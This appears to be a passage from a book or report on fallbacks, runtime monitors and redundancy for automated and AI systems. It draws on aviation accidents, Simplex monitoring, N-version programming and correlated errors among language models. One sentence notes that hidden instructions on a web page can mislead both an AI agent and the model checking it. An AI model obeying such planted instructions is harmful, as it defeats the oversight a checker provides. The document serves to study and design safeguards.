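Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, with a voice repeating "stall". Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. Alternate law still trims automatically, so over the next minute the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall with its nose still raised.

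The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped, although the angle of attack was now above 40 degrees. The aircraft was falling so steeply that its measured speed had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work, and without a valid reading there is no stall warning. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by pulling back, which silenced the warning and made the stall worse.

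The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall. Just under four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea at almost 11,000 feet per minute, killing everyone on board.

### What the fallback left to the crew

Throughout the flight, the control surfaces moved as the pilots ordered. Alternate law worked as designed, but it relied on the crew to recognise that the speed readings were unreliable, switch off the remaining automatic guidance, set a known nose angle and thrust, and then look up more exact values in a table.

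Neither co-pilot had practised this procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the warning was coming. In cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that sets off the warning. Both had also learned that flying too fast is dangerous, and the screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum. About 50 seconds into the continuous stall warning, the co-pilot flying said he had the impression that they were going fast, and reduced the thrust to idle.

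The flight director may have made matters worse. Its two bars on the display show the pilot which way to steer. Once the autopilot has disconnected, it stays off until somebody presses a button, but the bars came back by themselves whenever two speed readings agreed. Just before the long stall warning, they reappeared and indicated that the pilot should climb slightly. The BEA thought the co-pilot probably followed them.

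This crew's failure to carry out the procedure does not seem to have been unusual. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings, and it found no sign that any of those crews had carried out the procedure. Most crews who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. All 13 flights stayed within safe limits, mainly because the crews kept the aircraft steady, or descended a little, until the readings recovered. In another case in 2003, the pilots of a Brazilian A330 moved their sticks as far as they would go and still recovered. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, 13 successes in 13 attempts still leave a 1 in 15 chance that the next attempt fails.

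Regulators had classed the loss of all speed readings as "major" because they assumed pilots would diagnose it quickly. The BEA concluded that the accident did not support this assumption. A failure assessment that ends with the system reverting and the crew taking over therefore omits the most uncertain step, which is whether the crew will quickly diagnose the failure.

Staying in normal law would not necessarily have been better for the A330, because protections that act on false readings can push an aircraft into a dive. A better fallback would have left the pilots less to do. A computer can easily hold a fixed nose angle and thrust. On the later Airbus A350, the computers can switch to speeds estimated from other measurements, so the autopilot can remain on.

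### A monitor, a backup and a switch

A neural network that controls a machine needs a fallback even more than flight software does, because its developers cannot predict where it will go wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture for such machines because testing before deployment always leaves some situations uncovered. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it in 2001.

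Simplex has three parts. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, and nobody has to verify it. A safety controller is simple enough to verify but performs less well. A decision module, or runtime monitor, determines which of the two controls the system.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule for switching to the safety controller. At every interval, perhaps ten times a second, the monitor calculates what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the machine would remain safe, the complex controller's command goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over immediately, and the previous check has already established that it can keep the machine safe. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the complex controller does.

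Suppose an opaque AI system drives a car at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) towards an obstacle. The safety controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the distance needed to stop is:

d = vt + v² / (2a) = 50 × 0.5 + 50² / (2 × 5) = 25 + 250 = 275 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at least 275 metres before the obstacle. If it switches at 200 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 27 metres per second, or nearly 100 km/h. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 525 metres. If the fallback is a person who takes five seconds to react, the car needs 500 metres even on a dry road.

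The monitor also has to allow for the worst command the AI could give before the next check. If the checks are a tenth of a second apart and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the switching distance grows to about 283 metres. The sensors must be able to detect obstacles at that distance. If their range is only 200 metres, the monitor has to keep the car below about 42 metres per second at all times. These calculations don't require any knowledge of the network's weights.

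They do require accurate knowledge of the car. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it would not help if the brakes failed or if the computer that runs both controllers crashed. A monitor that switches too early will also brake for obstacles that the AI would have avoided easily.

The standards body ASTM International adopted the same basic design for aviation in its practice F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. Engineers disagree about how much they have to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic in advance, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup controller and checks its plans during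 operation.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. The backup controller keeps producing complete plans for reaching safety. The monitor checks each plan and stores the latest one that passes. If a new plan fails, the machine carries out the stored one. In simulations with groups of F-16 fighters, this method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks serving as controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. It allows a much more capable backup, but the proof now depends on the monitor's predictions of how the aircraft will move.

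### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the pilot in the position of the complex controller. It steers a fighter away from the ground when the pilot does not. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain. Often the aircraft is working properly, but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or busy with something else.

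The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, it first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times gravity and hands back control. One student passed out during a turn at more than eight times gravity, and the F-16 fell from above three miles to under 4,400 feet. The system pulled it up less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

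Auto GCAS has three requirements, in this order of priority:

1. Do no harm: it must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand.
2. Do not interfere: it must let the pilot fly low, fight and keep formation, and act only when a collision is otherwise coming.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground deliberately, and a system that kept pulling them away from it would be dangerous in combat. Pilots would also want to turn it off. Defence Blog reports that they have an override, which gives an alert pilot the final say and which an unconscious pilot does not need.

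The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Including the hours made the case for the system clear. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The rule of three used for flight hours gives 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 recoveries, provided real emergencies resemble the tests.

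The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground. The laboratory's estimate that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is less certain, because a count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

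The task suits a monitor unusually well because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and climbing is almost always safer than hitting the ground. The monitor's response does not depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it works equally well whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument. It should also work for an opaque AI pilot.

### What a usable fallback needs

A fallback needs five things, each of which can fail separately: a simpler mode that somebody has verified, a trustworthy trigger, regular practice, enough time, and a known safe state to reach.

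The simpler mode is of little use if it shares the weakness of the complex one. A second language model may repeat the first one's mistake, and nobody has verified either model. For the component that proposes airports, a better backup is a conventional program that lists every airport within range with a long enough runway. *GURU* applies the same principle to AI agents in engineering and operations. Trained agents propose solutions, a validated solver serves as the fallback, and explicit rules determine which one to use. This approach requires a validated solver, which does not exist for tasks such as negotiating a contract.

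Operators need a way to order a reversion themselves, because the automatic trigger may not recognise a fault. In November 2008 a crew near Perpignan in France was testing the low-speed protection of an A320. Water had frozen in two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, and because both gave the same wrong value, the protection never acted. The aircraft stalled and all seven people on board died. In 2014 the same kind of fault had the opposite effect on a Lufthansa A321. The stall protection pushed the nose down although nothing was wrong with the flight, and the pilots had to hold the stick back to stop the descent. They solved the problem by switching off an air-data unit, which forced the aircraft into alternate law.

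Even a low rate of false alarms can cause frequent needless switches, because monitors check so often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the checks are independent, it can raise only one false alarm in 36 million checks to switch needlessly no more than once in 1,000 hours. Engineers can measure distance to the ground well enough for this, but they can't measure whether an AI system's advice is harmful that well, so the trigger has to be another trained component with its own error rate.

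People have to practice for the conditions they will face in a real failure. The Air France co-pilots had each completed a simulator exercise on unreliable speed within the previous six months. But in the exercise they knew what was going to fail, and they did not get the many messages they received over the Atlantic. Pilots who rarely fly by hand may also lose the skill. The equipment has to be tested too, since a company that has never restored its data from a backup does not know whether it can do so.

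Designers can build in time for the fallback to work when the danger is predictable, as in the car. This is much harder when an action cannot be undone. Braking helps until the moment of impact, but no fallback can recall an e-mail that somebody has read or a payment that a thief has withdrawn, so the monitor has to intervene before the action takes place. Designers can create time for this by holding outgoing e-mails in a queue for ten minutes, or by keeping deleted files recoverable for a month. The delay helps only if a person or a reliable program examines the queue.

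A safe state is the hardest condition to meet, because some systems have none. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. An AI agent can stop at any time, but stopping halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Database software solves this with transactions, which either take effect completely or leave everything as it was, but there is no such mechanism for a half-finished negotiation.

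Suppose an AI system decides which ambulance answers each call. Switching it off would leave patients waiting, so stopping is not safe. The service could fall back on a simple rule, such as sending the nearest free ambulance, with human dispatchers handling the exceptions. More patients might die under that rule than under the AI system on a normal day, so the service would have to decide in advance how much worse the fallback may be, and for how long. The fallback would also work only if the service still employed enough dispatchers who knew how to use it, which means paying them even in years when it isn't needed.

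## Adding redundant channels that fail independently

An ambulance service that falls back on a simple rule accepts worse results until the main system returns. A duplicate channel can avoid that loss by taking over the whole job when the first one fails. This works only if whatever stopped the first channel does not also stop the second.

### Comparing and voting

A component can stop working, or it can keep running but give wrong output. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, gives the example of a radio altimeter that shows 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. A spare is enough if the altimeter stops working, but the system has to detect a wrong reading before it can deal with it, so designers run several channels at the same time and compare their outputs.

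The simplest arrangement is a command-and-monitor pair. One channel of a computer calculates the command for a control surface and the other checks it. If their results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself. The mismatch doesn't show which channel is wrong, so another computer has to take over. Airbus builds its flight control computers this way. On the A340-600, four of these computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and one is enough. Traverse and colleagues explain that three would meet the safety objectives and the fourth lets an airline take off with one out of order.

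With three channels, two can outvote the third. Measurements rarely match exactly, so computers often take the middle value, as the A330 does with its airspeed readings and the Boeing 777 with its radio altimeters. The function involved in the 737 MAX crashes relied on a single sensor, so it had no second reading to compare with the first.

### How shared causes change the arithmetic

Suppose that each of three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and that the system needs two of them. Any of three pairs could fail, so if failures are independent, the chance of losing the majority is about:

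3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all the channels together. The probability of such a cause occurring is 5% × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million, per hour. Independent failures add very little to this.

| Chance of losing the system, per hour | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100 in a million | 100 in a million |
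| Three channels, two needed | 0.03 in a million | About 5 in a million |
| Five channels, three needed | 0.00001 in a million | About 5 in a million |

The three-channel system is more than 3,000 times as reliable as a single channel if the channels fail independently, but only 20 times as reliable if they share 5 per cent of their failures. In the second case, adding two more channels would barely improve reliability, whereas reducing the shared fraction to 1 per cent would cut the failure rate to about a fifth.

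When the limit is strict, only a tiny fraction of failures can have a shared cause. Three channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours can meet the limit of 1 in a billion only if fewer than about 1 failure in 14,000 has a shared cause. Confirming this by counting would take tens of thousands of failures, which nobody could observe, so voting doesn't get around the limits of testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

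### Dissimilar flight computers

Two copies of a program fail on the same input, whereas two identical mechanical parts usually wear out at different times. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, recount that the backup unit shut down when a number became too large for the software to handle. The active unit shut down moments later for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

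Dissimilar redundancy means building duplicate channels differently, so that one fault is less likely to affect them all. The A320 therefore has two types of flight control computer, made by different manufacturers, one with a Motorola processor and the other with an Intel one. The command and monitor halves of each computer also run different software, which makes four programs in all. One type has simpler functions, so less can go wrong with it. Airbus still develops all four programs to the strictest standard and treats the differences as an extra precaution.

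The precaution has helped at least twice. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of the more elaborate type overheated because their batch contained a component that could not tolerate the specified temperatures. The simpler type took over. On an A340, an unusual fault in one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers, but the secondary computers remained available.

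Separate design teams do not guarantee dissimilar designs. Airbus used to let its two teams choose electronic components independently. Traverse and colleagues write that as the number of suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to choose the same components, so they now agree in advance to choose different ones.

The Boeing 777 has three identical flight computers, each with three computing lanes that use different processors. Accounts of the software differ. Ashmore and colleagues say that separate teams wrote it for the different lanes, although on an earlier Boeing project such teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Keith Hill, Boeing's chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, writes in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (1997) that Boeing dropped a plan to use three programming languages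 and compiled the same source code for all three processors. If Hill is right, the lanes protect against faults in processors and compilers, but any error in the source code is in all nine lanes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, so that a majority vote can correct the mistakes of any one version. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

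Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results from every version with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

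Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

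One of the shared mistakes concerned three points on a straight line. A program can recognise them by the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Contact between classmates is unlikely to explain such mistakes, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

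Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985 that failures can coincide just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 input in 10 is hard, and that every program fails on 1 per cent of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 of inputs, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times as often.

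Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They said that classroom programmers had used casual methods to write a small program, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. In their own study of six versions, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. On average, their program versions failed on 7 of every 10,000 inputs, a lower rate than any published for a UCLA experiment. They argued that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail together, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers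 less room to differ.

The critics' objection about scale was reasonable, and the original paper warned that its result might not extend to other programs. But a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, gave evidence against their claim that a more disciplined method would restore independence. It used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

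Diversity still reduced failures in both experiments. Knight and Leveson report that a single version failed on an average of 700 inputs per million, and a group of three failed on 40. In NASA's experiment, a single version failed on 6,000 per million and a group of three on 200. If Knight and Leveson's versions had failed independently at the same rates, a majority of the three would have failed on only about 1 input per million. In the three-channel arithmetic above, 40 failures per million corresponds to a shared fraction of 5 or 6 per cent.

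Later evidence is less encouraging for systems that need to be extremely reliable. In 2006 van der Meulen and Revilla studied more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. Ashmore and colleagues report that using different languages made the programs more diverse, but the benefit of using several versions shrank as the individual versions became more reliable. The programmers were hobbyists, so the effect may differ in aircraft software. Using more versions also won't correct a wrong requirement like the one behind the Warsaw accident. Developers might do more good by spending the money on testing or verifying one program, but hardly any of the experiments compared the two approaches.

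### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Three units each measured its speed, altitude, angle of attack and motion. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one unit began to send spikes, or brief false values, for everything it measured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) found that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The other two units worked normally throughout.

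The flight computers compared the three values for angle of attack and, when these agreed, used the average of the values from the first two units. If either of those two values differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, by which time a single spike had ended. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers returned to live data, they included it in the average. For example, if the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike was 50, the average would be 26 degrees, far above the stall angle.

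The computers reacted by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, this time to 3.5 degrees. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Constant false warnings of both stalling and excessive speed distracted the crew, who diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

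Two of the three units were right throughout, so the aircraft had enough good data. But all three primary computers used the same flawed rule for combining the data, which made the rule a common cause of failure. Taking the middle value would have excluded the spikes, but it would not have helped the A320 near Perpignan, because two of its three sensors had frozen at the same wrong value.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw. Airbus's engineers had not fully considered what frequent spikes would do. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, and one dive in that time is within the rate permitted for a hazardous failure. Airbus has since changed the algorithm so that false data from a single unit cannot affect it.

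Comparing channels can also shut down computers that are working. On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines A330 landed at Taipei, and its three primary computers switched to their rules for steering on the ground. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* quotes the investigators' finding that the command and monitor channels were far out of step, so the pilot's pedal movements made their rudder orders differ by more than the threshold. All three computers disconnected almost simultaneously, and the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and, according to the Aviation Safety Network, stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway with nobody hurt. The software had been used on 8.7 million flights without this problem. A wider threshold would have kept the computers running but also let larger errors through.

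### One AI model checking another

Developers often use one language model to check another's work, hoping that different models make different mistakes. Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming because, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out, they have made extra versions cheap. *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026), a talk given to engineers in May 2026, listed voting, with a question mark after it, as a possible safeguard for an AI co-pilot.

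In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest measurement of shared errors. They used several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
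|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less diversity than they expect. The models in the study are now old, but if the link with accuracy has held, newer, more accurate models will agree even more often.

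Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key. In 2024, researchers who checked a sample of questions from MMLU, the test used on Helm, estimated that about 6 per cent contained mistakes. Two good models that both answer such a question correctly would count as sharing an error. These mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, though, because they are subjective.

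The most likely causes are that many companies train on much of the same public text, use variants of the same architecture and reward similar answers. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a shared company or architecture, but could not directly measure the effect of shared data. The factors they measured explained between 34 and 62 per cent of the variation between pairs of models. They also cite research showing that different models represent information internally in similar ways. Some questions are also harder or more misleading than others, as some of Knight and Leveson's radar inputs were.

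Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. If the judge would give the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it could not identify correct answers to questions it got wrong itself.

The same problem affects groups of organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent received none. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, but an applicant whom one model wrongly ranked low could not rely on the next model to correct the mistake.

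### Measuring independence between models

Two models fail independently if one is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the other gets wrong than on any other case. The agreement rates above do not measure this directly, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. An organisation that wants to use one model to check another needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case and how often they give the same wrong answer.

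Suppose that two models each get 1,000 of 10,000 test cases wrong, and that a person investigates whenever the models disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 100 cases. If each case has three possible wrong answers and the models pick among them at random, they would agree on about 33 of those 100, and the person would miss those errors. Now suppose instead that both models are wrong on 400 cases and give the same answer in 60 per cent of them. The person would then miss 240 errors, about seven times as many, although neither model's accuracy has changed.

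The correct answers in such a test must come from a source other than the two models, such as experts, measurements or a conventional program. The cases should resemble those in service, and the tester should count the hard and dangerous ones separately. Planted errors can show whether the checker detects known kinds of mistake, but a good score on these is weak evidence that it will catch the mistakes the first model makes naturally. The number of cases limits what the result can prove. When either model changes, the tester has to repeat the measurement, because retraining can make two models more alike.

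A checker's independence also depends on what it reads. Hidden instructions on a web page that mislead an AI agent may also mislead a second model that reads the page to check the agent's work. A human reviewer who sees the model's answer before forming a view is not fully independent either.

When part of the task has a definite answer, it is better to check it with a different method than with a different model. The conventional program that removes short runways from the airport component's list shares neither training data nor architecture with the network, so the two are unlikely to make the same reasoning error. But if both take a runway's length from the same database and the entry is wrong, both will accept a runway that is too short.

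## Checking that the operator can take over in time

If a network and the program that checks it both accept a wrong runway length, only the pilot can still prevent an accident. Many safety assessments similarly rely on a person, as the last safeguard, to notice the failure and take control. Whether the person can do this depends partly on how automation has changed the job.

### The ironies of automation

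*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can make an operator's job harder while seeming to take it away. Its examples come mainly from industrial plants, with some from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, automating whatever they know how to automate and leaving the rest to people. Operators lose the easy work and are left mostly to watch the machine and take over in the rare, hard cases it cannot handle.

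Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators keep only by using them. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But operators take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and classroom lessons without practice do little to restore it.

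Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of the situation. People who ran plants by hand often came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for that. A company may not notice the problem for years, until the supervisors who learned the job by hand are replaced by people who didn't. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

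People are also poor at watching reliable machines. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

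In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch faults that an automatic system misses. Volunteers did several tasks at once on a simple flight simulator while the system monitored the engine gauges. They caught 82 per cent of the faults it missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant.

Checking a machine's decisions is harder still. A company usually installs a computer because it decides faster or more accurately than a person, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if the details matter, the computer should work by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Designers of conventional software can do this, but designers of a large neural network cannot, because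 nobody can follow the network's method, however slowly it runs.

### Adding up the time

A person can take over in time if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time the hazard allows.

Suppose the component that proposes airports has loaded a route that crosses a ridge too low. The aircraft flies at 120 metres per second and the ridge is 4,800 metres ahead, so the aircraft will reach it in 40 seconds. It needs the last 15 of those to climb clear, which leaves the pilot 25 seconds. With invented but plausible times, the sum might look like this:

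| Seconds to | Typical pilot | Slow pilot | Slow pilot with a spoken terrain warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Understand | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Decide | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Act | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 35 | 17 |

The typical pilot takes over with 13 seconds to spare, but the slow one is 10 seconds too late. A test that reported only the average would probably pass this design. The warning helps so much because it names the danger, which shortens the two longest stages. Training the pilot to press buttons faster would save only a second or two.

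Bainbridge thought an operator could work out what was happening and respond if a failure left several minutes. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. If a failure develops within a few seconds, a machine has to respond, whatever that costs. If no machine can do so reliably and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

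A takeover that usually works reduces risk less than people might expect. Suppose a failure is catastrophic whenever the crew responds too late, and 1 crew in 20 would do so. To keep catastrophes to 1 in a billion flight hours, the failure must occur no more than once in 50 million hours. If an analyst instead assumes that every crew will respond in time, the same failure may be classified as "major" and allowed to occur once in 100,000 hours, 500 times as often. Boeing made this kind of assumption about the 737 MAX.

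### MCAS and the single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. At a high angle of attack, they and their housings tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tailplane to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high, it started again five seconds later.

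At first, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces these decisions through internal documents. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but most of its evidence comes from Boeing's records.

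Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges sometimes damage them. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, built for the KC-46 Air Force tanker, had more safeguards. It used two sensors, acted only once per activation, and let a pilot stop it by pulling back on the controls.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS was working against attempts to trim the aircraft, and the same engineer asked for an investigation. A group of engineers and pilots decided that crews could manage and that a false sensor reading did not require a redesign. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, later told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could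 activate repeatedly.

### Four seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classified the danger of an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the controls and trim the aircraft again. Boeing also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", a tailplane that moves without a command. In that procedure, the crew switches off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trims by turning a wheel by hand.

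FAA guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to recognise and counter such a failure. A joint review by aviation authorities from several countries, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The reviewers noted that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

Boeing had its own evidence of this from 2012, when two of its pilots tried an unintended activation in a simulator during a tightening turn. One, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, and Boeing rated the failure in that manoeuvre as hazardous. The other took more than ten seconds and found it catastrophic, because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover. Boeing repeated this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It could find no record of giving any of them to the FAA, though no rule required it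 to do so.

The few seconds between those two reactions determined the severity class. If Boeing had assumed the slower reaction, a design that depended on one sensor would have broken the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

The simulator tests also left out most of what a real crew would see and hear. Boeing moved the tailplane as MCAS would, so the trim wheel turned, the controls became heavier and the nose dropped. But a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the co-pilot's. Boeing never tested how pilots would respond to all of this together. An alert was meant to warn the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it found out.

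Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 e-mailed the FAA to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The technical pilot wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew that the stronger version had been approved that day. MCAS was opaque to pilots because the manual left it out, which is a much simpler reason than why a neural network is opaque, and describing it in the manual would have helped.

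### Three flights

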